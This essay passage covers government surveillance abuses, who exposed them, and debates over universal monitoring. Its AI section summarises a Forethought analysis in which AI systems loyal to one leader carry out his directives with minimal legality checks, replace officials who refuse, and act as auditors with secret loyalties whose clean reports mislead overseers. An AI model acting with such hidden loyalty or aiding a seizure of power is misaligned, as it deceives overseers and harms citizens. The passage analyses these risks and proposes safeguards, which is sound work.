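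After Yoo left in 2003, his successors found serious faults in his reasoning. The *Unclassified Report On The President's Surveillance Program* (2009), by the inspectors general of five agencies, describes what followed. In March 2004 the White House asked the Justice Department for a letter stating that Yoo's opinions covered the programme. James Comey, who was standing in for the hospitalised attorney general, John Ashcroft, refused to certify it. Ashcroft also refused when two of the president's aides came to his hospital bed. Bush renewed the programme anyway, but agreed to changes after Comey and several others, including the FBI's director, prepared to resign. Comey later told the inspectors general that the original legal analysis "entailed ignoring an act of Congress".

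This refusal worked because the White House wanted those officials' signatures, and their resignations would have been politically damaging in an election year. It came 29 months after the programme began. Its main effect was that the NSA stopped collecting internet records in bulk that March, but the agency resumed in July after the FISA court approved the collection. The NSA's inspector general found no evidence that anyone had intentionally misused the programme, though. Officials had ignored a statute but, as far as anyone knows, had not spied on the president's opponents.

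Refusals can come from unlikely people. In July 1970 President Richard Nixon approved the Huston Plan, which would have given intelligence agencies more freedom to burgle and bug domestic radicals and open their mail. J. Edgar Hoover, who was still running COINTELPRO, objected, partly because he feared the FBI would be exposed, and Nixon withdrew his approval within days. Some of the plan's practices were already under way and continued.

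A refusal may also have no direct effect. In October 1973 Attorney General Elliot Richardson, who had just ordered the NSA to stop supplying Minaret reports, resigned rather than fire the prosecutor investigating Nixon. His deputy also refused, but the next official in line obeyed. The public outcry forced Nixon to accept another prosecutor, and Nixon resigned the following August.

Elections are a check only if voters know what happened. The *New York Times* learned of Bush's warrantless programme before the 2004 election but did not publish the story until December 2005. Poland's voters removed the Law and Justice government in 2023, which made the parliamentary inquiry into Pegasus possible, but the operators had hacked Krzysztof Brejza's phone during a campaign four years earlier. The person Sanchez worries about would also usually gain control of a monitoring system through an election.

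### Who exposed the abuses?

Outsiders as well as insiders have exposed secret abuse, though people often say that insiders are the real protection against it. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* credits the whole debate over NSA surveillance to one person, the NSA contractor Edward Snowden. The eight burglars who exposed COINTELPRO in 1971 had no connection with the FBI, which never caught them.

The table sorts 18 abuses and breaches, including a few not described earlier, by who first brought them to light. Christopher Pyle, a former Army intelligence officer, revealed the Army's files on civilians in a magazine article in January 1970. The Justice Department's inspector general found "widespread and serious" misuse of the FBI's powers to demand phone records, a finding Sanchez cited against his colleagues.

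| Who brought it to light | Abuses and breaches | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Current or former staff who went public | Army files on civilians, the warrantless programme of 2001, bulk phone records | 3 |
| Officials with a duty to check or report | NSA alert list, bundled domestic messages, searches of messages that mentioned a target, Carter Page applications, improper FBI queries, FBI filter searches, FBI demands for phone records | 7 |
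| Legislators and outside review bodies | Shamrock, Minaret, the Canadian spy service's unreported breaches, the Dutch agency's unrecorded transfers of data | 4 |
| Burglars, journalists and outside technicians | COINTELPRO, Pegasus in Poland, the tapping of Nikos Androulakis, MI5's false statements about Agent X | 4 |

People who broke ranks exposed only three of the 18 cases, or ten if official checkers count as insiders. The results are less encouraging for political capture. Six of the 18 cases clearly involved political targets: the Army files, COINTELPRO, Minaret, Poland, Greece and the FBI's searches for protesters and campaign donors. Insiders exposed only the Army files and the FBI searches.

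These cases are a biased sample because they exclude abuses that remain secret. The categories also understate how much outsiders rely on insiders. Senate investigators learned the full story of Shamrock only when Louis Tordella, a retired deputy director of the NSA, agreed to talk. But COINTELPRO's staff kept the program secret for 15 years, so a large workforce does not guarantee a leak.

### Replacing the staff with AI

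Rulers have always needed other people's cooperation. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could end that dependence. Soldiers, civil servants and engineers can refuse an order, work slowly or talk to a journalist, whereas an AI workforce could be loyal to a single leader. Forethought is mainly concerned with military coups, but it also expects that loyal AI in government could make surveillance, censorship and the targeting of opponents easier.

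In one of its scenarios, a popular president orders AI systems into every part of the executive branch. The systems put his directives first and make only minimal checks on whether an order is legal. When officials resign in protest, he replaces them with more AI systems that will not refuse his orders, so resignations no longer slow him down as they once would have.

Monitoring takes a great deal of labour, so automating it could have a large effect. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff, or roughly one for every 180 people, and many more unofficial informants. A country of 300 million would need about 1.7 million staff to match that ratio. Software that analyses messages and video could do most of this work.

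Fewer staff also means fewer possible leakers. Suppose that each person who knows of an abuse has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going public in any year, independently of the others. If 10,000 people know, the chance that someone goes public within a year is 63 per cent. If only 100 know, it is 1 per cent, and less than 10 per cent over ten years. Real people influence one another and agencies try not to hire likely leakers, so these numbers are only illustrative.

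A government might also use AI to replace the officials who approve and audit searches, even if only to save money. If the same model ran, approved and audited the searches, one instruction could change all three stages. Forethought also warns of secret loyalties, in which an AI system appears to serve an institution but serves somebody else. An auditor with a secret loyalty would be worse than no auditor, because its clean reports would give people false reassurance.

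Much of this, particularly coups by autonomous soldiers, depends on AI well beyond what existed when Forethought published its analysis in April 2025. Surveillance can be done with less capable AI, because detecting that someone has written to an opposition party doesn't require a model that can outthink generals.

AI might also strengthen the check. A model trained to refuse illegal searches has no career or family to protect, and would refuse the ten-thousandth request as firmly as the first. Forethought recommends rules that make government AI follow the law and not serve partisan interests, along with testing by independent groups. It also recommends using several suppliers for military AI, which would suit monitoring too. But it is hard to decide what a model should do when the law is in dispute. If a president calls protesters terrorists, a court orders searches of them to stop, and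 the president denies that the court has jurisdiction, a model that always follows the law still has to decide whose reading of it to accept. Whoever controls the training can also change what the model decides. Retraining a model to obey will make every copy obey, whereas a person dismissed for refusing may be replaced by someone who also refuses.

Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of its safeguards on the way to seizing power. It still thinks they would reduce the risk, because some are hard for one person to remove and because leaders may not consider seizing power until they see a clear opportunity. This is also a fair defence of ordinary legal safeguards. They might not stop a government that has already decided to ignore them, but they can make ignoring them less tempting and give opponents time to notice.

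### Whether to build

Bostrom's answer to Sanchez is that waiting for the danger to appear could be fatal, because a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to respond and a reliable system for universal monitoring would take many years to build. He adds that a careful project begun before a crisis might lower the risk of totalitarianism by pre-empting a worse project begun during one.

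The American and British records support part of Bostrom's argument, since legislators rushed through the USA PATRIOT Act and Britain's emergency retention law but spent most of a year on the better supervised Investigatory Powers Act. FISA is evidence against his claim that building a careful system in advance would pre-empt a worse one. It was written in calm after a long investigation and was in force on September 11, but within weeks the White House bypassed it because officials thought its procedures too slow. Bostrom could reply that nobody would bother to bypass a system that already monitored everything. That may be true, but such a system would also be far more dangerous under a later government that wanted to abuse it.

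Bostrom thinks some extra risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance this century of a threat that only universal monitoring could contain, and that a system built early would contain it half the time. Building the system would cut the chance of catastrophe by half a percentage point. If it also raised the chance of lasting tyranny by two percentage points, it would be worth building only if the tyranny were less than a quarter as bad as the catastrophe. If the chance of such a threat were 20 per cent, it would be worth building even if the tyranny were almost five times as bad. Bostrom's case therefore depends on how likely such a threat is.

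Nielsen is more hesitant about Bostrom's system and suspects there are other solutions, but he still wants somebody to try to design his "provably beneficial surveillance". He notes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about most East Germans, and that he would have predicted much worse abuses by now. Existing surveillance systems lack outside oversight, rarely face real competition, and rarely split the work among people with different motives. He thinks designers could fix these faults, and cites the messaging app Signal as an example of what happens when the people in charge put users first.

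His proposal works only if harm is low because of good design rather than the present government's restraint. The known record is not enough to tell which explanation is right, because Sanchez's imaginary cameras would also have an excellent record until the wrong person took over. Competition is also hard to reproduce in a state system, because people who distrust Signal can delete it but cannot opt out of a government's monitoring.

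Some critics think that strong controls could do more harm than the danger they are meant to prevent. Those who oppose the proposal to control the world's supply of AI chips argue that whoever ran such a regime would hold great power and might use it to make authoritarian rule permanent, which could be worse than human extinction. They reject the comparison between controlling chips and controlling uranium, because a government can guard uranium without watching everyone who uses electricity, while strict control of chips would reach into all of their many legitimate uses. Other critics add that a universal monitoring system would attract the people it was meant to stop, since running it would be the most effective way to do harm.

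This argument holds only if the controls are severe and the resulting regime lasts. Light controls, such as the export rules that some of these critics accept, create much less power. Severe controls don't guarantee that a regime lasts, and the Stasi's surveillance did not keep East Germany's government in power. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig while thousands of police and soldiers stood ready, and the local leadership decided not to use force. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. If AI did the jobs of the people who held back, history would be a much weaker guide to how long such a regime could last.

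Others would rather control a few dangerous things than watch everybody, and Bostrom himself suggests starting this way. He would check laboratories and their suppliers more closely, improve protection for whistleblowers, and favour work that is mainly protective, such as better air filtration and outbreak monitoring. Ćirković proposes mapping possible technologies in advance, so that governments know which lines of research to avoid, though a good map would also help anyone looking for a weapon.

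Narrow controls work only if a dangerous technology needs something scarce. Bostrom warns that they cover only some threats and may stop working, for instance if cheap machines let people make DNA at home. When a technology does need something scarce, narrow controls largely avoid Sanchez's objection, because a new government would inherit records of laboratories and their suppliers instead of everyone's conversations.
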